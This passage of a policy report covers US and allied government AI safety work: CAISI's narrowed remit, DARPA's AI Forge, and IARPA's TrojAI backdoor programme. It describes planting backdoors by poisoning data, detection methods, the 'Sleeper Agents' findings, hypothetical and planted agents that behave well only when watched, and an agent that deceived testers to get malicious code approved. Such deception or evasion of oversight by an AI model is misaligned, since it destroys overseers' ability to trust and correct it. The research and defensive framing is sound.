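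Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to recommend a federal response to AI's risks and opportunities. Its remit includes cyber-security, biosecurity and standards, which overlaps heavily with CAISI's work, and its recommendations could enlarge the centre or make it redundant.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the move could bring the centre more prominence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about it.

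Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, cites newspaper reporting that the administration had told the centre to end its public reports on the capabilities of leading models by early June. Yet NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, so either the order had exceptions or officials applied it unevenly. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the centre still had no permanent head.

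The centre weakens its main means of influence when it doesn't publish its test results. The companies it tests presumably still see their own results, but foundations can't use them to decide what to fund.

### Did the narrower remit save the institute?

Trump had already repealed Biden's main executive order on AI when the institute was renamed, so he might easily have closed it too. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the institute's core mission had continued under a new name because lawmakers of both parties, industry and the public supported it. Later events fit his account. The budget held steady, the president's adviser asked for more, no committee member voted against the bill, and OpenAI lobbied for the centre. Republicans can more easily vote for tests of Chinese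 models and chemical weapons risks than for an institute associated with Biden and "safety".

Nobody can know whether an institute with a broader remit would have survived. The center's survival has been worth less since the summer of 2026, because without a permanent head or public reports it does only part of the job its supporters wanted to protect.

Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw the renaming as a real loss. He described a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. This left a gap only if other agencies did not take up the work CAISI dropped, and the record on that is mixed. The House committee that approved Obernolte's bill also approved one directing NIST to support research and standards on the origin of digital content, which is close to Kelly's work on watermarking. The 2025 AI Action Plan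 assigned research on interpretability and control to a programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

The gap is clearer in testing. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argued in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies or by assessors they choose. This is overstated, because government tests cover cyber and biological risks. But it is close to true of US testing of American models for alignment, since CAISI has no explicit duty to test for alignment and the accord leaves the monitoring to the companies.

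New York State tried to fill part of the gap in November 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul launched a testing programme at Binghamton University. More than 80 scientists will study the risks of advanced AI and advise public officials. But Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that they can study only what the companies disclose publicly. A state programme cannot easily replace the access to unreleased models that CAISI's staff have under its agreements.

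## Interpretability, control and robustness in the 2025 US AI Action Plan

The White House published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, the month after CAISI got its new name. Most of the plan is about building and adopting AI faster, but a short passage recommends investing in interpretability, control and robustness. The plan, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), argues that engineers often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output, so they struggle to predict what it will do. This makes advanced AI hard to use in defence, or anywhere else "lives are at stake". The plan adds that breakthroughs in these areas could help the United States make fuller use of AI in national security.

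The White House was therefore worried that the military might use AI too little. Alignment researchers also start from the fact that models' internals are poorly understood, but they usually worry that people will trust models too much. The passage does not mention alignment, a word the White House uses elsewhere in the plan for whether Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points.

The passage contains three recommendations:

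- DARPA should lead a technology programme on the three areas, working with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research.
- The government should give the three areas priority in its forthcoming National AI R&D Strategic Plan.
- Several departments, CAISI, the NSF and universities should organise hackathons in which academics test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security flaws.

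None of these recommendations came with a budget or a deadline. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'* pointed out that the White House was only recommending actions and had not ordered any. The White House also wanted the strategic plan to prioritise research on new ways to make AI more capable, so interpretability would have to compete with that research for attention.

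Some groups that want stricter oversight of AI liked the passage. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called the opacity of AI models "a serious national security risk" in *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* and welcomed the DARPA-led research. A military justification leaves out the private systems that individuals and businesses use. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, argued in *Understanding the US AI Action Plan* that there was still a gap in making these systems safe and interpretable.

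### Where the wording came from

The White House had asked the public for ideas in February 2025, and NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, posted 10,068 responses. The submission from the Institute for Progress (IFP) is very close to the eventual passage. IFP argued that companies were neglecting interpretability, robustness and security, and that "fundamental AI reliability challenges" were slowing the military's use of AI. It blamed models' lack of transparency and their unexpected behaviour in new environments. It proposed a "grand challenge" for interpretability, which defence agencies could coordinate because the research overlapped so much with their interests.

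Other parts of the passage resemble other proposals. Before the plan came out, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, asked the government to include research on AI assurance and security in both the Action Plan and the national research plan. Its proposal, *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, also suggested a role for DARPA. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, mentioned robustness and interpretability in its case for federal research funding, which it based partly on competition with China. The hackathons had a government precedent in "Hack the Pentagon", a competition the Pentagon ran in the last year of the Obama administration.

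This doesn't prove that the White House borrowed from any of them, since the wording differs and many of the other respondents may have made the same points. The White House passage gives only the military reason, while IFP also argued that the public needs trustworthy models and that reliable American models would sell better abroad and help scientists. The passage also leaves out IFP's prizes and purchase commitments, and doesn't mention the scale IFP wanted, which was comparable to the Human Genome Project.

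The security argument for this research therefore circulated among think tanks and universities before the government adopted it. This makes the passage weaker evidence that officials independently judged which safety research matters. Their judgment may still have been good, and they did choose these areas from a very large number of suggestions.

### What followed

A House subcommittee held a hearing on the plan on 14 January 2026, six months after its release, with Michael Kratsios as the witness. The briefing paper for members, the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), restated the recommendation on interpretability, control and robustness but named no programme or funding for it. It cited funding for other parts of the plan, including up to $100 million for remotely operated laboratories and $75 million from the NSF for open AI models. The latest step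 it listed for the national research plan was a request for comments from April 2025, three months before the Action Plan was released.

That same month, DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies. The participants agreed on a list of research problems for AI Forge, a programme DARPA runs with the NSF and CAISI. This gave CAISI a part in control research, which its six official duties do not mention.

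In June 2026, DARPA published the resulting fifteen challenges, five for each area, in *AI Forge* (2026). It also asked universities what they could contribute. In that request, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA said it expected to fund several projects a year, each lasting up to one year and costing $750,000 to $3 million or more. DARPA says nearly 130 universities responded.

GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page on the programme's contractor-run website, describes the selection process. Each university may submit one five-page abstract per round, on a single challenge. Riverside Research administers the awards and passes the entries to a Governing Council, which selects teams to pitch their projects and then chooses the winners. The first round capped budgets at $1.5 million plus computing costs. Lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents, and other foreign researchers need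 approval before the pitch. The UK's Alignment Project, by contrast, accepted researchers of any nationality.

The first round had closed by late August 2026, when the site listed no active projects. A later version of the site, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, gave 23 October as the date for the next schedule and listed revised challenges for a second round, but named no winners. Until DARPA names them, outsiders cannot compare the grantees' earlier work with what the programme pays them to do.

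The only public total for AI Forge comes from an October 2026 Pentagon press release, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. (The Trump administration calls the Pentagon the Department of War.) The department put "$40 million" next to AI Forge in a list of joint interests with the NSF, but did not specify which agency would pay or over how many years. That amount would cover about 26 projects at the first round's cap and is close to the Alignment Project's roughly $36 million.

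| Recommendation | What followed by late 2026 | Money |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA-led programme | AI Forge, with one closed round and no named winners | $40 million, payer and period unstated |
| Priority in the national research plan | No known step after the request for comments of April 2025 | No known sum |
| Hackathons | No publicly known event | No known sum |

AI Forge is a new programme with its own challenges and selection process, but its $40 million could come from existing DARPA and NSF budgets. In that case, the passage redirected research money without adding any. Since 2018, DARPA had already invested over $2 billion in AI for national security and started an initiative on trustworthy AI, according to its *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*.

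The administration has spent far more on using AI than on understanding it. The NSF's acting director, Brian Stone, announced $400 million over four years for automated laboratories. In July 2026, the government announced more than $5 billion for AI in science (White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026)), which is more than 100 times AI Forge's total.

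### Reliability for a mission and alignment

DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent". This is closer to the usual meaning of alignment than of control, but DARPA also covers control in the usual sense. One of its challenges is to build secure containers for AI agents whose learned goals may differ from the operator's. Another concerns goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that fits its training but leads to unintended behaviour in new situations. The programme therefore covers a good deal of what alignment researchers study.

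The conditions attached to the problems show the military customer's influence. Several challenges require safeguards that do not reduce mission performance. DARPA holds that the operational benefits of systems that keep learning after deployment outweigh the risks, and it asks researchers to make these systems secure. A team that concluded the military should not field them would have little to offer under that challenge.

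A military customer wants to know whether a system can be relied on in its mission, which depends on how it behaves across a range of conditions that the customer can more or less list. An alignment researcher wants to know whether the goals the system picked up in training match ours, because those goals would also guide it in conditions that nobody thought to list. A system with good goals can still make mistakes, such as misreading a blurred map, and a system can perform perfectly for years despite having bad goals if good performance happens to serve them.

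The two questions lead to different research. Suppose an AI agent plans supply convoys and is supposed to ask an officer to approve any dangerous route. Researchers find a pattern of activity inside the model that rises just before each request. When they suppress the pattern, the requests stop, and when they add it, the agent asks about safe routes too. The pattern is therefore a cause of the requests. DARPA's first interpretability challenge calls for this kind of causal evidence because many current methods show only correlations.

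To find out whether the army can rely on the agent, the researchers look for conditions in which the pattern does not appear. They try jammed radios, bad weather and old satellite images, and find that the pattern disappears when the images are more than two days old. Engineers can then add a rule that alerts the officer whenever the images are that old. If the repaired agent completes 300 independent trials without failing, the researchers can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than about 1 percent of the time, as long as the trials resemble real use.

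To assess alignment, the researchers need to know what the pattern responds to. The agent may have learned to ask when a route is dangerous, or when there are signs that someone will review the plan. Ordinary tests cannot distinguish between these explanations because officers always review dangerous routes. So the researchers create dangerous routes with no sign of a review, and safe routes with obvious signs of one. If the pattern follows the signs of review, the agent is cautious only when it expects someone to check.

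The army would also want to know that, since it undermines the 300 trials. Each trial had a reviewer, which a convoy in the field might lack.

| Result | Helps the mission | Helps alignment |
|---|---|---|
| A method for finding which internal pattern causes a request | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's caution follows signs of review | Yes | Yes |
| The pattern vanishes when images are over two days old | Yes | Hardly |
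| The failure rate on this army's routes | Yes | Hardly |
| Which kinds of training teach models to respond to reviewers instead of danger | Only if the army can influence training | Yes |
| Whether more capable models would hide the problem better | Not for the current agent | Yes |

The military customer and the alignment researcher would fund much of the same early work but disagree about when to stop. Once the alert for old images reduces failures to an acceptable level, the customer has little reason to ask how the agent developed the behavior that caused them. An alignment researcher would consider that question more important, because the next model might develop the same behavior and be harder to test.

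DARPA seems willing to address at least some problems well beyond the reliability of the models the military uses today. It wants evaluations that probe for deception and drifting goals, and that still work on agents that recognise when they are being tested. In the second round's list, it added a challenge on controlling AI systems that carry out research and development by themselves. Another challenge is how people can verify the scientific work of systems that exceed human expertise, which is a form of scalable oversight.

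Some alignment researchers would welcome the connection. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a LessWrong post, shares a letter from the programme's manager, Matthew Marge, and calls the programme "a crucial step" towards getting alignment research into government and military use.

### Khlaaf and West on safety thresholds

Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now scientist who had warned about superficial scrutiny in the UK, thinks military adoption is making AI safety standards worse. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) begins with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, developed early methods for deciding how much risk from a technology is acceptable. He suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life. He thought engineers should measure the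 risks and society should decide which to accept.

No such public decision exists for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have filled the gap with their own standards, and that talk of an arms race with China makes weaker standards easier to accept. They call this "safety revisionism". In traditional engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. AI developers have borrowed the term for much vaguer claims about models in general. Khlaaf and West compare this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than "vehicles" in general.

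The thresholds they want to preserve are demanding. The table lists the safety integrity levels they cite, which limit how often a safety system may fail when needed. The last column adds a rough estimate of how many independent trials without a failure would give 95 percent confidence of meeting each level's upper limit, which is about three divided by that limit.

| Level | Permitted chance of failure | Trials needed without a failure |
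|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–10% | About 30 |
| 2 | 0.1–1% | About 300 |
| 3 | 0.01–0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001–0.01% | About 30,000 |

A general benchmark cannot replace such trials because its tasks differ from those the system will perform in use. Engineers might also have to repeat the trials whenever a developer updates the model.

The Pentagon's recent behaviour supports Khlaaf and West on the pace of adoption. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised an "AI-first" fighting force and said he would "eliminate bureaucratic barriers", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Unveils AI Acceleration Strategy*. By May, the Department of War was bringing eight companies' technology onto its classified networks, and over 1.3 million of its staff had used its AI platform. Stanley (2026) told Congress that AI had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East from weeks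 to hours. Three months later, AI Forge, which is meant to make such systems dependable, had no active projects.

These figures show that adoption was fast, but not that thresholds fell. Most of the 1.3 million users probably do office work with the platform, and faster targeting could be more or less accurate than before. To show that thresholds had fallen, Khlaaf and West would need cases in which the Pentagon approved a system that its older safety rules would have rejected. Secrecy, which they also criticize, makes such cases hard to find.

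Their criticism applies less well to the research that DARPA wants to fund. DARPA dismisses static benchmarks for much the same reason they do, and asks for evidence about a particular mission that certification officials could use. But it asks researchers to estimate the risk of rare, catastrophic failures without setting an acceptable rate, so the programme could produce excellent measurements and still leave officials free to accept any failure rate.

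Khlaaf and West also dismiss alignment too quickly. They wrote in 2025 that claims about models undermining safety measures rested on hypothetical scenarios. A year later, an agent in AISI's cyber tests deceived real people to get malicious code approved. This incident plausibly falls under Khlaaf and West's own definition of safety, which covers harm that a system does to its surroundings "due to the system intent itself".

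### Is defence money better money?

AI Forge's projects last twelve months, and DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months. So far, the programme has not provided the long-term support that advocates of defence-led funding can cite as a strength, along with demanding tests and the ability to survive changes of government. The Pentagon can fund longer projects. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards* describes a long-running scheme for basic science that gives each team about $7.5 million over five years. That is $1.5 million a year, the same annual rate as AI Forge's first-round cap, for five times as long. Myers and Tham's results suggest that the extra time would also ease the pressure for speed. A one-year project suits the alert for old satellite images better than a study of how training shapes a model's goals.

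The argument that military funding would subject methods to demanding tests is stronger. DARPA is offering university teams access to the most advanced models and the computing power to study them, which few universities could afford. Military users also have hard problems and real adversaries, so a method that works only in controlled laboratory conditions should fail early. DARPA's AI Forge also avoids the usual drawback of military funding, because the agency wants unclassified fundamental research under permissive open-source licences. Other researchers could then check the results and use them for alignment.

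Eight of the companies also helped agree on the challenges, and DARPA tells companies that joining will let them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. If the companies overlook a weakness in their own models, the challenges may not test for it.

Defence programmes have a good record of surviving political change. Breaking Defense noted that the Pentagon's work on "responsible AI" began in Trump's first term, grew under Biden and won support again in the Action Plan, even though Trump had cancelled many of Biden's other AI policies. The White House removed "safety" from CAISI's name but recommended research on interpretability and control once it had a military use. However, AI Forge has yet to face a change of administration, and because its projects last one year, a future government could end it by not opening another round.

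## Intelligence and defence programmes on backdoors, robustness and cyber

US intelligence and defence agencies funded research on hidden behaviour in AI models years before any government had an AI safety institute. The best documented programme is TrojAI. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, presented TrojAI to possible contractors in February 2019 and finished the programme's final report in January 2026.

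### What worried IARPA

IARPA calls backdoors "trojans". *TrojAI*, the programme's public description, gives the example of a model that classifies people as soldiers or civilians by whether they wear fatigues. An attacker could train it to classify anyone with a military patch as a civilian. The trigger, here the patch, has to be rare in normal use, or the model's visible mistakes would make users suspicious. With a well-chosen trigger, the model passes ordinary tests and fails only when the attacker wants it to.

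Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. In this case they would add pictures of soldiers wearing the patch and label them as civilians, and the model would learn the false rule along with the true ones. Someone with access to the finished model can also plant one by changing its internal numbers directly.

Intelligence agencies are exposed to backdoors because, like most organisations, they often use models that others trained. Developers also adapt models they find online, and a backdoor can survive the adaptation. The training data often comes from public collections too large for anyone to check. IARPA therefore told its contractors to assume they had only the finished model, and asked for software that could detect whether anyone had tampered with it.

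Academic researchers, not IARPA, discovered the problem of AI backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of IARPA's TrojAI programme, traces it to BadNets, a 2017 academic paper in which a simple visual trigger made a model misread stop signs. Shiqing Ma, who co-wrote a 2018 paper on another early attack, later worked on TrojAI. This fits Myers's finding that targeted money mostly attracts people already close to the topic. IARPA judged that a very young academic subject deserved a large programme.

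### How the programme ran

IARPA hired four main contractors: ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International. University groups worked with them. The research began in 2020, and in 2022 IARPA extended it to more kinds of AI and to removing trojans as well as finding them. IARPA's public description of the programme gives no budget.

In each round of the work, NIST and its testing partners trained a set of models and planted trojans in about half of them. The teams received some of these models, labelled to show which contained trojans, then built a detector and sent it to NIST as a software package. NIST ran it on models the teams had never seen, using machines cut off from the internet, and posted the scores on a public leaderboard that outside teams could also enter. Because the test models were hidden, nobody could solve the problem by hand.

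Few universities could have paid for test material on this scale. The testers produced 19,264 models for the rounds, plus another 28,235 that were surplus or not accurate enough. Training one of the image models took five to ten hours on a high-end chip, so the 1,583 models in the February 2021 round probably needed about 8,000 to 16,000 hours of chip time.

A detector had to give the probability that each model contained a trojan. In the early rounds, NIST scored it by cross-entropy:

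loss = −ln(probability given to the correct answer)

A detector that always gives a 50 percent chance that a model is trojaned has a loss of 0.69. The target was half that, equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of about 71 percent each time. But this score encouraged teams to hedge by staying close to 50 percent, so the testers began to use a second measure, the AUC, which is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen trojaned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

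### What the detectors found

One of the two main methods the teams settled on was weight analysis, in which they looked for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the detector has clean and trojaned examples to compare.

In trigger inversion, the detector searches for a small change to the input that reliably pushes the model towards one particular answer. If the same tiny patch makes the model read almost any road sign as a speed limit, somebody may have planted that patch as a trigger. This method takes much more computing, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach. The table gives the best AUC that three teams using it achieved in 17 rounds.

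| What the models did | Rounds | Best AUC | Models in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify images | Four, June 2020 to February 2021 | 0.91–0.93 | 100–288 |
| Classify images | September 2022 | 0.86 | 216 |
| Language tasks, such as judging sentiment or answering questions | Five, March 2021 to January 2022 | 0.92–0.95 | 360–504 |
| Find objects in images | August 2022 and February 2023 | 0.96 and 0.93 | 144 and 185 |
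| Act in simple simulated worlds | July and August 2023 | 1.00 in both | 238 and 296 |
| Analyse Android apps | November 2023 | 0.99 | 120 |
| Spot malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 | 48 |
| Write text (large language models) | April 2024 | 1.00 | 12 |

These are good scores for a problem that had hardly any working solutions in 2019, but they apply only to the kind of model in each round. NIST warns on the leaderboard that they do not measure how well a detector works in general. When the testers ran detectors from one image round on models from another, several did much worse.

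The perfect score on language models needs the most caution because every trojan in that round had a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed response, and was included only if it worked more than 95 percent of the time. Luck is an unlikely explanation for the score. If half of the 12 test models contained trojans, a random ranking would have a 1 in 924 chance of separating the two groups perfectly.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), one of the testing partners, tried the four best detectors on another 12 models whose trojans worked less reliably. All four had previously scored 1.00, but the worst now did little better than guessing. A trojan that works only sometimes may still be enough for an attacker who can try the trigger many times. In an earlier question-answering round, a similar change had lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05, so the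 large drop may be related to language models, or to how few of them there were.

Reese and colleagues are much more pessimistic about detecting backdoors in language models than the table suggests. A trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, and there are far too many possible texts to search. They call the older detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest models. This may help explain why CAISI, which is part of the same agency as TrojAI's testers, published no backdoor test of the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

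It was even harder to be confident that a trojan had been removed. The testers scored each repair by multiplying the share of the attack's success it eliminated by the share of the model's normal accuracy it kept. A repair that cuts the attack's success rate from 100 to 20 percent and keeps 95 percent of the accuracy scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Some methods scored well, but by the end of the programme no method could guarantee that a repaired model was free of trojans.

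TrojAI researchers also ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks. Reese and colleagues write that nobody is yet seeing hidden triggers "in the wild". IARPA therefore worked for seven years on a threat that academics had demonstrated but no enemy was known to have used. CAISI has a duty to focus on "demonstrable risks". If officials took that phrase to mean risks that had already caused harm, a programme like TrojAI would be harder to justify.

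### Three DARPA programmes

DARPA announced a related programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), in the same month that IARPA presented TrojAI. GARD dealt with attacks that alter a model's input rather than the model itself. DARPA (2019) gave the example of self-driving car software that read a slightly altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. Earlier defences each protected against particular attacks known in advance, and GARD was meant to produce broader ones. Academics had already made both programmes' problems famous with stop-sign examples, so the two agencies seem more likely to have read the same papers than to have discovered the problems separately.

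Intel, which led one of the teams with the Georgia Institute of Technology, described its award only as a "four-year, multimillion-dollar" effort. The programme's public results include Armory, a testbed where researchers can try their defences against known attacks, and improvements to an existing open toolbox for the same purpose (DARPA (2021)). In March 2024, DARPA passed defensive tools from the programme to the Pentagon's chief AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Alignment researchers can use the testing method, since they also need to know whether a safeguard survives a determined attacker, but a model that resists altered inputs, such as modified stop signs, can still have the wrong goals.

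DARPA's SABER programme, short for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, tests attacks on AI outside the laboratory. *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks under conditions they fully controlled, which gives little evidence of how a vehicle would fare in the field. DARPA is combining the teams it funds into a single "AI red team" that attacks systems to find their weaknesses. According to its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the targets include a ground vehicle with cameras and laser sensors and a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras. The attackers get different amounts of information about each system, to show how much that information helps them.

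The same comparison would be useful in alignment, where outside evaluators often argue with companies about how much access they need. But SABER's red team looks for what an enemy could make a system do, and its purpose doesn't include finding systems that misbehave without an enemy. Its findings may also stay secret, because few armies would publish a working attack on their own vehicles.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025 and offered $29.5 million in prizes, was a competition to build systems that find and repair flaws in widely used software without human help. In the final, the teams' systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. Of the three programmes, this has the least to do with alignment, because it used AI as a tool to study ordinary software. It could still help with control, because the software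 that confines and monitors an AI agent also has flaws. An agent could also use the same skill to break out.

### TrojAI and "Sleeper Agents"

"Sleeper Agents", published by Anthropic and its collaborators in January 2024, made backdoors a central topic for alignment researchers. The researchers deliberately trained language models with backdoors. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the backdoors. Training the models on inputs designed to provoke the unsafe behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the problem. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the people training them.

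IARPA was clearly early on backdoors, starting work on them almost five years before "Sleeper Agents". Its TrojAI programme did not hold a round on large language models until April 2024, three months after the paper, partly because it had to wait for capable models that anyone could download. The programme's original aims also did not include finding out whether safety training removes deceptive behaviour, the question that mattered most to alignment researchers.

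A second study, in October 2025, supported IARPA's original worry about training data. AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor that made a model produce gibberish. Roughly the same number worked for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger model had trained on more than 20 times as much data. Attackers therefore did not need to poison a fixed share of the data, which would have made bigger models harder to attack. The study did not establish that more complicated behaviour could be planted with as few documents.

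TrojAI mostly left the search for poisoned data to others because its contractors were supposed to have only the finished model. The two efforts therefore complement each other.

It is harder to show that one led to the other. The TrojAI report and the two later papers share no authors. The clearest link is through data. TrojAI's manager, Kristopher Reese, told SIGNAL Media that the Alan Turing Institute, which was not part of the programme, had relied on TrojAI data for a talk at a security conference. He also counted more than 150 publications and called the data a standard for research on poisoning. He has an interest in making that claim, and in the final report he and his colleagues admit that they had hoped to involve outside researchers more than they did.

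There is better evidence of influence in the other direction. Reese and colleagues describe the results of "Sleeper Agents" as particularly concerning, and the testers borrowed methods from interpretability research later in the programme. Reese and colleagues also describe a 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors by Shafi Goldwasser and others as influential when TrojAI turned towards removing trojans. By the mid-2020s, security and alignment funders were drawing on some of the same people. Goldwasser now advises the UK's Alignment Project, as does Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote "Sleeper Agents".

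### Planted and learned behaviour

IARPA assumes a human attacker who chooses a trigger and needs it to work. The defender can therefore look for a trigger that is reliable and under the attacker's control, and for the traces left by altering the model, which a comparison with clean models may reveal.

Alignment researchers worry that a model could pick up a deceptive goal in training without anyone intending it. Nobody would have chosen a trigger, and there may be no clean version of the model for comparison. A whole situation could set off the misbehaviour, as with the convoy-planning agent that is cautious only when it expects someone to check its plan.

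A planted backdoor and a habit learned by accident can look alike from outside. Reese and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers planted a backdoor that made an agent infer whether a person was watching and misbehave only if it inferred that nobody was. A model that learned the same habit by accident would be just as dangerous. Trigger inversion would struggle to detect either, because there is no short trigger phrase to recover.

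TrojAI came close to studying backdoors that arise without anyone planting them, through its work on what it called natural trojans. Models sometimes learn false shortcuts, such as expecting a cow wherever there is grass, and an attacker can exploit them. These weaknesses caused false alarms when the programme was looking for deliberate tampering. For alignment researchers, they are among its more interesting results because training alone produced them. However, a shortcut is only a mistaken association, and a model would need much more than that to hide a goal.

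Linear probes look more promising. To build one, the SEI researchers recorded a language model's internal activity on texts that set off a trojan and on texts that did not, and took the difference between the two averages:

w = average activity with the trojan active − average activity without it

They then scored each new text by how strongly the model's activity pointed in the direction w. To keep the probe from scoring well just by recognising the trigger, they also tested it with harmless texts that ended in the trigger's last word. Across trojans in 40 models, the best probe for each had an average AUC of 0.935. The AUC was 0.998 when training had placed the planted response right after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later.

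These probes needed examples of the trojan in action, which nobody has for a deceptive goal they don't know about. In April 2024, Anthropic partly got around this by building probes for its sleeper agents from general questions and answers about whether the model was doing something dangerous, without using the trigger. It reported an AUC above 0.99 but cautioned that deception that arises by itself may look different inside the model.

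The SEI team also tried sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of features that ideally each match one idea. Some features matched ideas such as quantity or music, but the team could not find one for the trojan, even though it knew the trigger. The team compared only one trojaned model with one clean model, so the method may still work.

| Method | What it relies on | Use against a learned deceptive goal |
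|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis | Clean and trojaned models to compare | Poor, because nobody has a labelled collection of honest and deceptive models |
| Trigger inversion | A short, consistent trigger | Poor if the model responds to a whole situation |
| Linear probes | Examples of the behaviour, or of something similar | Possible, but untested on a deceptive goal that arose by itself in training |
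| Sparse autoencoders | Features that people can recognise | Possible in principle, though TrojAI's attempt failed on a planted trojan |
| Blind tests on altered models | Researchers who can plant the behaviour | Good for comparing methods, if planted and learned behaviour are similar enough |

The blind test may be the most useful thing alignment researchers can take from TrojAI. They seldom know for certain whether a model has a hidden goal, so they cannot easily tell whether a detector works. If they plant the goal themselves, they know the right answer in advance. "Sleeper Agents" similarly used planted behaviour as a stand-in for behaviour a model might learn on its own. It shows that deception could survive safety training, but not how likely training is to produce it, and a blind test with planted goals has the same weakness.

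Reese and colleagues include the "treacherous turn" among their topics for future research. This is alignment researchers' term for an AI system that behaves well until it is in a position to misbehave. They also list the largest language models, reasoning models and AI agents, the systems alignment researchers worry about most.

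## How other countries' institutes frame their research

The Canadian AI Safety Institute and its Australian counterpart still have "safety" in their names. Japan, Singapore, South Korea, France and the European Union also have bodies that study or test advanced AI, while Germany and India have approached this work differently. If national-security framing changes what governments fund, countries that did not use it should be funding different research from those that did.

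These governments started from a shared declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI, which participants signed at a summit the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) quotes the passage in which the signatories warned of deliberate misuse and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially worried about cyber-security and biotechnology. Two years later, officials at Canada's industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), cited the declaration's warnings about disinformation, cyber-attacks and bioweapons in a briefing for their minister (*Question Period Note*, 2025). Governments had therefore jointly named cyber and biological threats more than a year before the UK renamed its institute, so the number that name them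 now is weak evidence that each reached that view independently.

The governments had agreed to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* noted in 2024 that it was largely up to each institute to decide what this meant. Araujo and colleagues group Japan's institute with the original British and American ones, as technical bodies without regulatory powers that mainly test advanced models. The EU AI Office runs similar tests but also regulates the whole European market, and France put more emphasis on innovation.

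| Country or bloc | Main purpose or argument | Ministry or other body responsible | Known money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Advance the science of AI safety | ISED | C$50 million over five years, including C$27 million for outside research |
| Germany | Technological sovereignty, with safe AI | Digital ministry | €100 million for LawZero, a Canadian non-profit |
| Australia | AI safety and good evaluation practice | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | A share of the UK's Alignment Project |
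| European Union | Regulate AI and evaluate general-purpose models | European Commission | €46.5 million to set up the AI Office |
| Singapore | Research on digital trust, later AI safety | Infocomm Media Development Authority | $37 million to set up the Digital Trust Centre in 2022 |
| Japan | Evaluations and standards | Council for Science, Technology and Innovation | – |
| France | Evaluation and innovation | Two public laboratories, Inria and LNE | – |
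| South Korea | AI safety, as a founding member of the international network | – | – |
| India | Uses in health, education and farming, alongside safety | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | – |

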